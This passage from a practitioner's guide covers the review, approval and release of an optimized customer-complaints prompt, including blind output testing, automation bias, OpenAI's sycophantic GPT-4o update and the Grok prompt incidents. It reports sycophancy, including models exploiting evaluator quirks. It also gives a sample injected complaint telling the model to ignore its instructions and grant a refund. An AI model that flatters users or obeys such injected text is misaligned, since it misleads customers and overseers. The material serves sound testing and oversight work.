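The handlers keep lines 1 to 3 and check that the replies have become shorter, because something else in the prompt could still keep them long. If the prompt had contained a sample reply of 145 words, for example, deleting line 5 might have made little difference. The handlers also report both deleted lines to the people who maintain the score, since a later search could find the same shortcuts. The judge's rubric needs a clearer instruction about length, and the model could receive a daily list of streets without power, which would serve the legitimate purpose behind line 4.

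Nobody looked at the 400 held-out complaints while making these edits, so the company can use them once more to compare the shortened prompt with the seed. None of these complaints comes from Alder Street. The shortened prompt makes as many misses and false alarms as the full one did, so its penalty is still 246 and it keeps the full prompt's improvement over the seed.

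## Having people test the outputs

The shortened complaints prompt scored better on held-out examples and its wording is sensible, but neither is strong evidence about the quality of the replies it produces. Someone who reads the replies can catch problems that the penalty, the rules and the judges don't cover, such as a condescending tone or a private detail sent to the wrong person.

### A physician's edits to optimized prompts

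*Do Clinicians Know How to Prompt?* (Yao, Jaafar and colleagues, 2023) studies prompts that turn doctor-patient conversations into sections of a clinical note. Its optimizer, like ProTeGi, rewrites the prompt in response to written criticism. When GPT-4 both optimized the prompts and wrote the summaries, ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference note, rose from 25.0 to 30.0. A licensed physician and two people without medical training then edited the optimized prompts.

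After the physician's edits, ROUGE-1 fell to 28.8, and a measure of whether the right medical concepts appeared barely changed, from 35.3 to 35.6. But in an expert review of 100 random cases, the summaries from the physician's edited prompts were preferred 75 times and those from the optimizer's prompts 22 times, with no preference in the other three. Yao and colleagues attribute this partly to fixed formulas, such as writing "None" wherever the conversation contained no information, which the optimizer's prompts tended to require and the physician tended to delete. Edits by people without medical training lowered the score for medical concepts to 32.7.

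The physician was comparing the optimizer's work with their own, so some of the preference may have been for familiar wording. Hiding the source would only partly solve this, because someone who has just deleted a formula will recognize the notes that still contain it. The study also used models from 2023. Still, the score and an expert's preference clearly moved in opposite directions, and the expert could give a reason.

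The energy supplier has a similar problem because its two handlers edited the winning prompt themselves. So it also asks a third handler, who has seen neither prompt, to read some of the replies.

### A blind comparison of the old and new prompts

The company compares the seed prompt with the shortened one as follows.

1. Draw complaints that nobody has used to write, choose or edit a prompt, and run both prompts on them as the live system would, with the account history included.
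2. Have the reviewer read the complaint first, and note how urgent it is and what a good reply must contain.
3. Show the two replies side by side as A and B, and decide at random for each complaint which prompt's reply is A.
4. Hide which prompt produced which reply, all the scores and the judge's comments.
5. Ask whether either reply contains a serious fault, and only then which one the reviewer would rather send. Allow "no difference" as an answer.
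6. Leave space for any other concern.
7. Give 30 of the complaints to both handlers, who work on them separately.

Labels can change how people rate a text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators rated identical texts lower when a label attributed them to AI, even if the label was false. When reviewers compare two replies to a complaint, both come from a model, but labeling one "optimized" or "new" could also affect its rating. Reviewers may also want a prompt to win because they spent weeks on it, or to lose because they dislike the project.

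Blinding also makes surprising results easier to believe. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, physicians rated one-line summaries by a language model higher for accuracy, completeness and usefulness than summaries by other physicians. If the raters had known which summaries came from the model, their opinion of the technology could have explained the result.

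Reviewers may guess the source anyway. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* cites a study in which clinicians correctly identified 73% of the messages from GPT-3.5 but only half of those from doctors. With ten of each, they were right about 62% of the time. The energy supplier can ask its reviewers at the end which replies they think came from the new prompt, and if they are right about half the time, the blinding worked.

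The score is withheld because people who see a machine's verdict first tend to drift towards it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. In the same literature, explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but they reduced it when the AI's output was easy to check compared with doing the task alone. A judge's fluent comment on a reply is therefore also worth withholding from the reviewers until they have finished.

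### Which errors need an expert

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and planted the errors. The workers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Accuracy was 21% on one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

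A written guide is a poor substitute for knowing the subject. Almost any employee can see that a reply gives the wrong account number, but recognizing dangerous advice about a boiler takes training in gas safety.

Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no difference after adjusting for the workers' characteristics. In a test before release, a missed fault is usually worse than a false alarm, so the energy supplier lets its reviewers flag a reply with one click and asks for the explanation later.

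The 30 shared complaints show how far the handlers agree and give a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one handler finds four serious faults in these replies, the other finds three, and two faults are on both lists. The second handler found two of the first one's four, which suggests a detection rate of about half. The second handler's three faults would then be about half the total, so the estimated total is six. Together the handlers found five, so about one remains. The calculation assumes that a fault one handler misses is no harder for the other to find. Subtle faults are usually harder for everyone to find, so the true number is probably higher.

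### How many outputs to read

A random sample of new complaints can estimate how often a prompt fails. If a fault affects a share r of all outputs, the probability that n random outputs include no example of it is

P(no example) = (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

If a prompt mishandles the 2% of complaints that come from relatives or neighbours, a random sample of 30 outputs has a 55% chance of containing none of these failures.

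The formula also works in reverse. If reviewers find no failures in n outputs, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3/n

| Random outputs read | Chance of missing a 2% fault | Upper bound if no output fails |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 13% | 3.0% |
| 150 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

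A sample of 100 with no failures is therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%, or nine bad replies a day. Published evaluations are sometimes much smaller. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, resident physicians gave eight positive ratings out of nine for overall confidence. The Wilson interval for that result runs from about 56% to 98%, and the paper calls for a larger sample.

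The table assumes that future complaints will resemble the sample. A week in July contains few heating failures, so the energy supplier also needs complaints from the winter. The table also assumes that reviewers recognize every failure they read, but they will probably miss some.

### Samples aimed at likely failures

Reading at random is an inefficient way to find rare faults. A targeted sample deliberately includes more of the cases in which someone expects trouble:

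- complaints from small groups, such as people who write on a customer's behalf or in a second language
- very long complaints, or short ones followed by pages of account history
- replies that the judge graded highly although they broke a rule, or on which two judges disagreed
- hostile inputs, such as a complaint that tells the model to ignore its instructions and confirm a £500 refund.

Suppose the handlers compare the two prompts on 150 random complaints. They prefer the new prompt's reply 52 times and the old one's 49 times, and see no difference in the other 49. A near tie is unsurprising, because the instruction to draft a reply is the same in both prompts. The handlers then collect 30 complaints from relatives and neighbours, which takes about five days. The new prompt's reply discloses the customer's medical condition, which the model read in the account history, to the relative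 or neighbour in six of the 30 cases, compared with one for the old prompt.

Nobody had written a rule against this, and the judge gave all six replies at least 4 out of 5 because they were correct and courteous. The likely cause is line 3 of the prompt, which mentions customers in fragile health. The handlers had approved that line because of its effect on the scores and could hardly have predicted how it would affect the replies.

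A targeted sample measures the failure rate only for the kind of input it targets. Six failures in 30 is 20%, but these complaints make up only 2% of the total, so the fault affects about 0.4% of all replies, or a little over one a day. A random sample of 150 would have had a 55% chance of missing it. To estimate an overall rate from several targeted groups, the company has to weight each group's rate by the group's share of all complaints. It can't do this for hostile inputs that the testers invented, because nobody knows how often customers will send them.

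The handlers add a line that forbids the model to mention health or account details to anyone except the customer. On the 300 newly labelled complaints, the penalty stays at 173. The handlers wrote the line in response to the first 30 complaints from relatives and neighbours, so they need another 30 to test it. No reply to the new 30 reveals anything private. The upper bound on the disclosure rate for such complaints is then 9.5%, which would still allow about 17 disclosures in thirty days.

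### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release in which the company's measurements looked good but some of its testers were uneasy. OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. OpenAI says it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

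OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a practice it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

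OpenAI then had to choose between good measurements and the testers' subjective impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which it says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

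OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The second explains that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update also included several other changes. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

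OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its offline evaluations and user trials. It committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and publish known limitations with each update.

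The software developer Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated evaluations and user trials overrule the vibe checks. This describes the decision fairly, but the case is weaker evidence for trusting testers' instincts than it seems. The testers had noticed something without identifying it, and OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt similar unease before other releases that turned out fine. A company that stopped for every vague doubt might never release anything, but it can postpone a release for a few days while the testers collect the outputs that bothered them and someone works out what those outputs have in common. Doing so might have led OpenAI to the missing test.

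The user trial also had people test the outputs, and its result was misleading. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, sycophantic models may exploit quirks in human evaluators to make their responses look preferable without improving them. Human approval, like any other score, can therefore be faulty. This is why the complaints reviewers answer the question about serious faults before they say which reply they prefer.

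This case involved an update to a model's parameters, not a prompt optimizer, so it isn't evidence of how often optimized prompts become sycophantic. But a score can reward agreeable answers whether a program uses it to train a model or to choose a prompt, and Biddulph and Carroll's optimizer did produce a prompt that told the model to confirm the suspicions of trusting users. In both settings, changes that look good separately can also cause problems when combined, so the people who test a prompt should read outputs from the exact version the company intends to use.

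### How often reviewers miss errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. People may follow wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

The closest experiment to the complaints case is a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors.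 Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply that contained an error.

Other experiments have found smaller effects, though they measured different things. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an estimate, saw an AI's suggestion and could then revise their estimate. They switched to the AI's side of a decision threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public. Cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, but the cadets had no similar advantage in accepting correct advice.

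Some evidence suggests that these effects are weaker in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the tasks. In the studies where experts did something close to their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent. But most of the physicians in the message study missed errors even though they were also experts at a familiar task, so the company can't assume that experienced handlers will avoid the bias.

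Paying for accuracy may not help. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus for finishing in the top tenth, but the bonus had no meaningful effect. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, even after adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so another factor may explain the difference. Still, it is a poor choice to use only testers who admire the system.

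None of this measures fatigue directly. The pathology experts abandoned correct judgements about as often under time pressure as without it, but their errors seemed larger when they were rushed. Being tired is different from being rushed, and reading the 150th complaint of the day may be worse than either.

The energy supplier can test its reviewers by planting replies with known faults among the real ones, some early in a session and some late. Some of the faults should be omissions, such as a missing emergency number. *For the record*, a review of automatically written medical notes, warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is absent.

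Suppose the handlers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60% (with a 95% interval of 39% to 78%). If a fault occurs in 2% of outputs, they would then notice it in only 1.2% of outputs. The chance that they miss it entirely in 150 random outputs would be 16%, compared with 5% if they caught every instance, and they would have to read about 250 outputs to bring it back to 5%. If they caught only 30%, close to the physicians' rate, the chance would be 41% and they would need to read about 500.

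### Green's criticism of human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that human checks can do harm even when everyone means well. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

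Green first claims that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its errors, which is harder than making a prediction unaided. In London, police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in the United States, by contrast, often override risk-assessment algorithms, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining more people. Green also reports that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

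Green also argues that requiring checks that don't work makes a flawed system look safe and shifts the blame to its operator. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Green replies that the chief and the suppliers had chosen to use the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96% of the time.

The evidence on human review is more mixed than the first claim suggests. *For the record* cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The type of task probably explains much of the difference. A clinician who was at a conversation can tell that the transcript is wrong, but a judge can't check whether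 a defendant will commit a crime. Green also says better design could help, including asking people for a preliminary decision first, but he doubts it would remove the problem.

Green's argument concerns people who judge an algorithm's output at the moment of each decision. Testing before release differs because the testers can reject the whole prompt, and the company can measure how well they detect faults. It is closer to his recommendation that an agency justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

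At the energy supplier, his criticism applies most directly to the employees who will check and send each draft. If a prompt fails 2% of the time and they catch 60% of the bad replies, about 72 will still reach customers every thirty days. The company might be tempted to accept such a prompt because it expects employees to catch the bad replies, but they may well catch fewer than the handlers did in the test, since they will have 300 drafts a day to check and no second reply to compare each one with. The owner should therefore measure the daily check with planted faults too before she relies on it.

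## Approving, releasing and withdrawing the prompt

The handlers have changed the complaints prompt twice since the search ended, and the company has not yet tested the latest version, which includes the privacy line, on the held-out set. This is easy to miss when several people test a prompt in turn, because each may have seen a slightly different version.

### The order of checks

The energy supplier puts five checks between the search and its customers, and each can stop the release.

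| Check | Who carries it out | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed rules on format and content | A program | An unreadable output, a reply over 150 words, or a broken rule on money or safety wording |
| 2. Held-out measurement | An analyst who did not run the search | No clear reduction in the penalty compared with the seed prompt |
| 3. Review of the text | Two handlers and the compliance officer | A line with no legitimate purpose, or a missing rule that nobody can explain |
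| 4. Output testing | A handler who has not edited the prompt | A serious fault in a reply |
| 5. Sign-off | The head of customer service | An open objection, or a risk she won't accept |

The checks that take the least time and computation come first. A program can count words with almost no computation, the held-out test takes 800 runs of the target model, and the two human checks take days. If anyone edits the prompt, the new version goes back to the first check. Here the version with the privacy line produces the same marks on the 400 held-out complaints as the previous version, so its penalty is still 246.

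The head of customer service signs because she answers for the complaints and has less reason than the people who ran the search to want its result released. She can't override a failed check. If a rule turns out to be wrong, she can change it, but only in writing and for all candidates, and the prompt then goes through the checks again.

### Fixed checks and the LLM reviewer

Some companies will have a language model review each change as well. In Wahi's system, a change has to satisfy two conditions:

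apply the change only if M = 1 and T = 1

keep it only if R(new prompt) ≥ R(old prompt)

M is 1 if the change passes every fixed check, T is 1 if the LLM reviewer approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The fixed checks include a size limit, normally at most two edited instructions and one added example. If M is 0, the system rejects the change even if the reviewer approves it. The reviewer reads the change before the system measures R because reading it takes far less work than running the tests.

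An LLM reviewer shouldn't be able to overrule a fixed check, such as a program that counts examples. The reviewer reads text that another model wrote to get approval, and a good argument can sway the reviewer but not the program. The reviewer should judge what a fixed check can't, such as whether a rule merely memorizes a test case.

In about 50 iterations on ten test suites, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals.

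| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The system passed a canary case | 1 |

The first row contains the six changes the reviewer had approved. The worst fall, from 88.9% to 33.3%, would be from eight passes to three in a suite of nine cases. If each iteration applied about one change, roughly one in eight changes made the system worse despite the reviewer's approval.

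Wahi is too generous in calling each of the 13 a bad promotion that did not happen. The two rejections for extra examples occurred because the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples per turn while the fixed check allowed one. The placeholder case is doubtful because Wahi's accounts of it conflict. Rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case, so some of the six reversed changes may have been harmless. The rule for keeping a change can also let harmful ones through. A change that repairs one case and breaks another leaves R the same, and the system keeps it even if the broken case matters far more.

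Wahi also admits that the reviewer has the usual faults of an LLM judge, and that most of the held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case was worth 12 to 25 points. The best evidence comes from the largest suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones, but that held-out gain is only two cases.

A fixed check can be wrong, as the limit on examples probably was. When that happens, a person should correct it and run the checks again. If the LLM reviewer could waive a check, that check would be no more reliable than the reviewer.

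### Approving every change or approving limits

A prompt needs more of these checks when a bad output can do more harm. A team that uses a prompt to write titles for its own meeting notes can apply a few fixed rules, read 20 outputs and start using it, because whoever sees a bad title can correct it. The complaints prompt needs all five checks, because a missed emergency can leave someone in a house with a gas leak, and the customer never sees the mark that caused the delay and so can't correct it.

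The company also has to decide whether to approve each change to the prompt, or to approve a set of limits once and let the optimizer release any change that stays within them.

The main argument for having a person approve every change is that they can object to something nobody thought to forbid. For example, no list of limits would have mentioned Alder Street. A reader who follows the changes may also notice when several reasonable edits start to work against each other, as OpenAI suspected had happened with the GPT-4o update.

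The argument for limits is that reviewers can't give every change careful attention. Suppose the optimizer proposes 50 changes a month. If three reviewers each spend two hours on every change, that takes 300 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. More likely they will spend ten minutes on each and approve almost everything, and their approval will make the prompt look safer than it is. Green makes a similar argument about human oversight of government algorithms. With limits, people can think hard about the rules once, and a program will apply them the same way to every change. Corrections also reach customers sooner.

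Limits have to apply to measured behaviour as well as to the text, since a few sentences about honey and dolphins would pass most limits on wording. The program should also compare every new version with the last one that a person approved. If each change may instead raise the penalty by 2% over the version before it, ten changes can raise it by 22%.

The energy supplier expects one or two releases a month, so it has time to approve each change. Later the owner might let changes to the greeting and layout of replies be released without her approval, provided that the urgency marks on a fixed set of complaints stay the same and a handler reads a sample every month. Changes to lines about urgency, safety, money or privacy would still need her signature.

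### The Grok incidents of May and July 2025

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, twice had to explain in 2025 how a bad instruction had reached the public. People wrote the prompts in both cases, so the incidents are no evidence of how often optimizers go wrong. They are evidence about release controls, which a company needs whoever writes the prompt.

On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, and it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes a statement in which xAI called the change unauthorized and admitted that it had bypassed the existing review of prompt changes. xAI did not say who made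 the change or how they bypassed the review. It promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. An unauthorized change in February had already caused political censorship, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said the July incident began when an update to the code around the prompt unexpectedly added a set of outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The bot posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

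A copy of the statement on the page *Groks instructies* lists 11 added instructions. Several are sensible, such as those telling the bot not to promise users any action and to make clear when it was guessing. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt and testing what changed, much as the handlers did with the complaints prompt. It blamed three lines. The first told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI said these lines sometimes led the bot to ignore its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

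A reviewer could easily approve the second and third lines, because matching the tone of a post does harm only when the post is hateful. Testing the bot's replies to hostile threads would have been more likely to expose the problem. xAI said it normally tests the bot together with its system prompt before releasing changes, but it did not say whether it had tested the July update this way. A company that reviews only what it calls prompt changes may release an update to the surrounding code without review.

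Afterwards xAI deleted the added instructions, simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, and added more monitoring and pre-release processes. Publishing its prompts, as it had promised in May, had not exposed the problem. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated that history by hand, and he recommends updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

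Outsiders can't check xAI's diagnosis because its statement gives no results from the ablations. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed its public instructions over the weekend of 4 July to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. That change may have contributed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and notes that the revised prompt still encouraged such claims if evidence supported them.

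### The release record

A release record should contain the text that the model actually receives, including anything the surrounding code adds. Published prompts are often less complete. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, but Future of Life Institute notes a report that they leave out the descriptions of the model's tools. An internal record can't leave out anything that affects the outputs. The energy supplier records:

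- the full text of the prompt, with a version number
- the version and settings of the target model
- the versions of the scoring function, rubric, judge and sets of examples
- the result of every check, including failed ones, and the reason for every edit
- the known faults, and the risks the owner has accepted
- who signed and when, and what the company will go back to if it withdraws the prompt.

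Wahi's system also records how many attempts each change needed. This practice is worth copying because a change that passed only on the third attempt deserves closer review.

The live system can also use the record to block unapproved changes. Before processing each complaint, it compares the fixed part of the prompt with the approved text and stops if they differ. A check like this could have blocked both changes at xAI if it had examined the final assembled text and if the people making the changes could not also edit the approved copy.

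### Limited release and withdrawal

MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong*, a practitioner's comment on the May incident, recommends releasing prompts progressively and using measurements to decide when to roll back. This advice is untested, but the arithmetic supports it. If the new prompt handles one complaint in ten, a fault reaches a tenth as many customers each day. However, rare faults also take ten times as long to appear. The privacy fault that the handlers found affected about 0.4% of replies, so with 30 complaints a day it would have turned up about once every eight days. A small release therefore can't replace the targeted tests.

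The company chooses the trial complaints at random so it can compare them fairly with the rest. It uses measures the optimizer never saw: how many customers complain again within a week, how long an urgent case waits for a person, and how much of each draft employees rewrite. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse every override of an AI system, which here means each time an employee changes a mark. Customer ratings are a useful addition but a poor trigger on their own, since users also seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o.

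None of these measures reliably reveals a missed emergency, because nobody may notice it until harm is done. During the trial, a handler therefore reads each day's 30 complaints before seeing the marks. Over 14 days that is 420 complaints, about 84 of them urgent. The prompt missed 10 of the 80 urgent complaints in the held-out set, so the handler should expect ten or eleven misses. The owner sets the limit at 17 misses. A prompt as good as the held-out test suggested has about a 3% chance of reaching that limit by bad luck, while one that misses a quarter of urgent complaints, as the seed prompt did, has about an 87% chance.

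A single serious fault should end the trial, such as a reply that gives dangerous advice or reveals a customer's illness to a neighbour. Any handler on duty can withdraw the prompt without asking permission, but only the owner can restore it. A mistaken withdrawal gives the company a day or so of extra work, which is much less serious than the harm a customer could suffer while a handler waits for permission.

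Restoring an earlier version helps only if that version is acceptable. The seed prompt missed twice as many urgent complaints as the new one, so if the energy supplier withdraws the new prompt, it has to go back to having employees judge urgency, and it must keep enough of them free to do so. Employees also have to correct the withdrawn prompt's mistakes. The company stores the prompt version with every output so that they can find and reread each complaint the faulty version marked "not urgent".

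### Review after a change of model

A new target model can undo the gains from an optimized prompt, even if the model is better overall. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) give some indirect evidence in *Optimization before Evaluation*, a study from the software company SAP and Stanford University. They ranked five models from 2024 on eight tasks, first with one standard prompt and then with a prompt optimized for each model.

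Kendall's tau measures how closely the rankings agree. It is roughly the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau averaged 0.23 over the eight tasks, so only about six pairs in ten kept their order. On three tasks where the optimizer also chose demonstrations, the average was 0.36. After optimization, a small open model with 8 billion parameters came first on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, ahead of three commercial models.

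Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization only once, and rankings change easily when scores are close. They also did not test whether a prompt made for one model works on another. The task most like marking complaints was sorting requests to a digital assistant into three types. It had a tau of 0.95, and optimization hardly affected any model's performance on it. This study is therefore a weak reason to expect trouble with the urgency marks. The sentence that helped InstructGPT but did worse than the older phrase on PaLM 2-L is more direct evidence that a prompt's benefit may not transfer to another model.

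When its supplier replaces the model, the company runs the seed prompt and the approved prompt on the new model and repeats all five checks. If the approved prompt no longer beats the seed, the company starts a new search. Some suppliers may update a model without changing its name. To detect this, the company runs the same 100 complaints every week and checks whether more marks have changed than normally change between two runs.

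### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require designers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. DLA Piper explains that the oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice anomalies and interpret its outputs correctly. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

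According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26(2) also requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These articles concern oversight of a system in use, so a company that follows them still needs its own procedure for approving a prompt.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The date for high-risk systems built into products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026).

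If the energy supplier has customers in the EU, its compliance officer should get legal advice on whether the complaints prompt is high-risk under the EU AI Act. Drafting replies about bills probably isn't high-risk, but assigning an urgency mark that decides how soon an engineer hears about a gas leak is closer to critical infrastructure.

### The release decision for the complaints prompt

The owner originally asked for every urgent complaint to reach a person within the hour, and the prompt does not achieve this. With 60 urgent complaints a day, missing 10 in 80 means missing seven or eight each day (95% interval about 4 to 13). This is about half the 15 that the seed prompt would miss, but the marks still aren't safe to rely on alone. She therefore approves a trial in which a person still reads everything.

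| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Version 4: the two seed sentences, the rule on urgent complaints and the privacy rule |
| Target model | The version used in the tests; any other needs a new review |
| Approved | A 14-day trial on one complaint in ten, chosen at random |
| Not approved | Sorting complaints without a person reading them |
| Evidence | Held-out penalty of 246, compared with 452 for the seed prompt; 10 of 80 urgent complaints missed, compared with 20; no clear difference in which replies the handlers preferred |
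| Known risks | Missed emergencies; up to 9.5% of replies to relatives and neighbours may still reveal private details, although 30 tests found none; handlers caught only 12 of 20 planted faults |
| Reading | A handler reads every trial complaint within the hour, before seeing its mark |
| Relatives and neighbours | Employees write these replies themselves. The model drafts replies to all such complaints, about 84 in 14 days, and handlers check the drafts without sending them. If none reveals anything private, the upper bound falls to 2.6% |
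| Daily check | The analyst plants faulty drafts to measure how many employees catch |
| Withdraw at once | One reply with dangerous advice or a private detail, 17 missed urgent complaints, or a difference between the live prompt and the approved text |
| After withdrawal | Employees take over, and reread every complaint that version 4 marked "not urgent" |
| Who can withdraw it | Any handler on duty, or the compliance officer |
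| Signed | Head of customer service, with no open objections; new decision due after 14 days |
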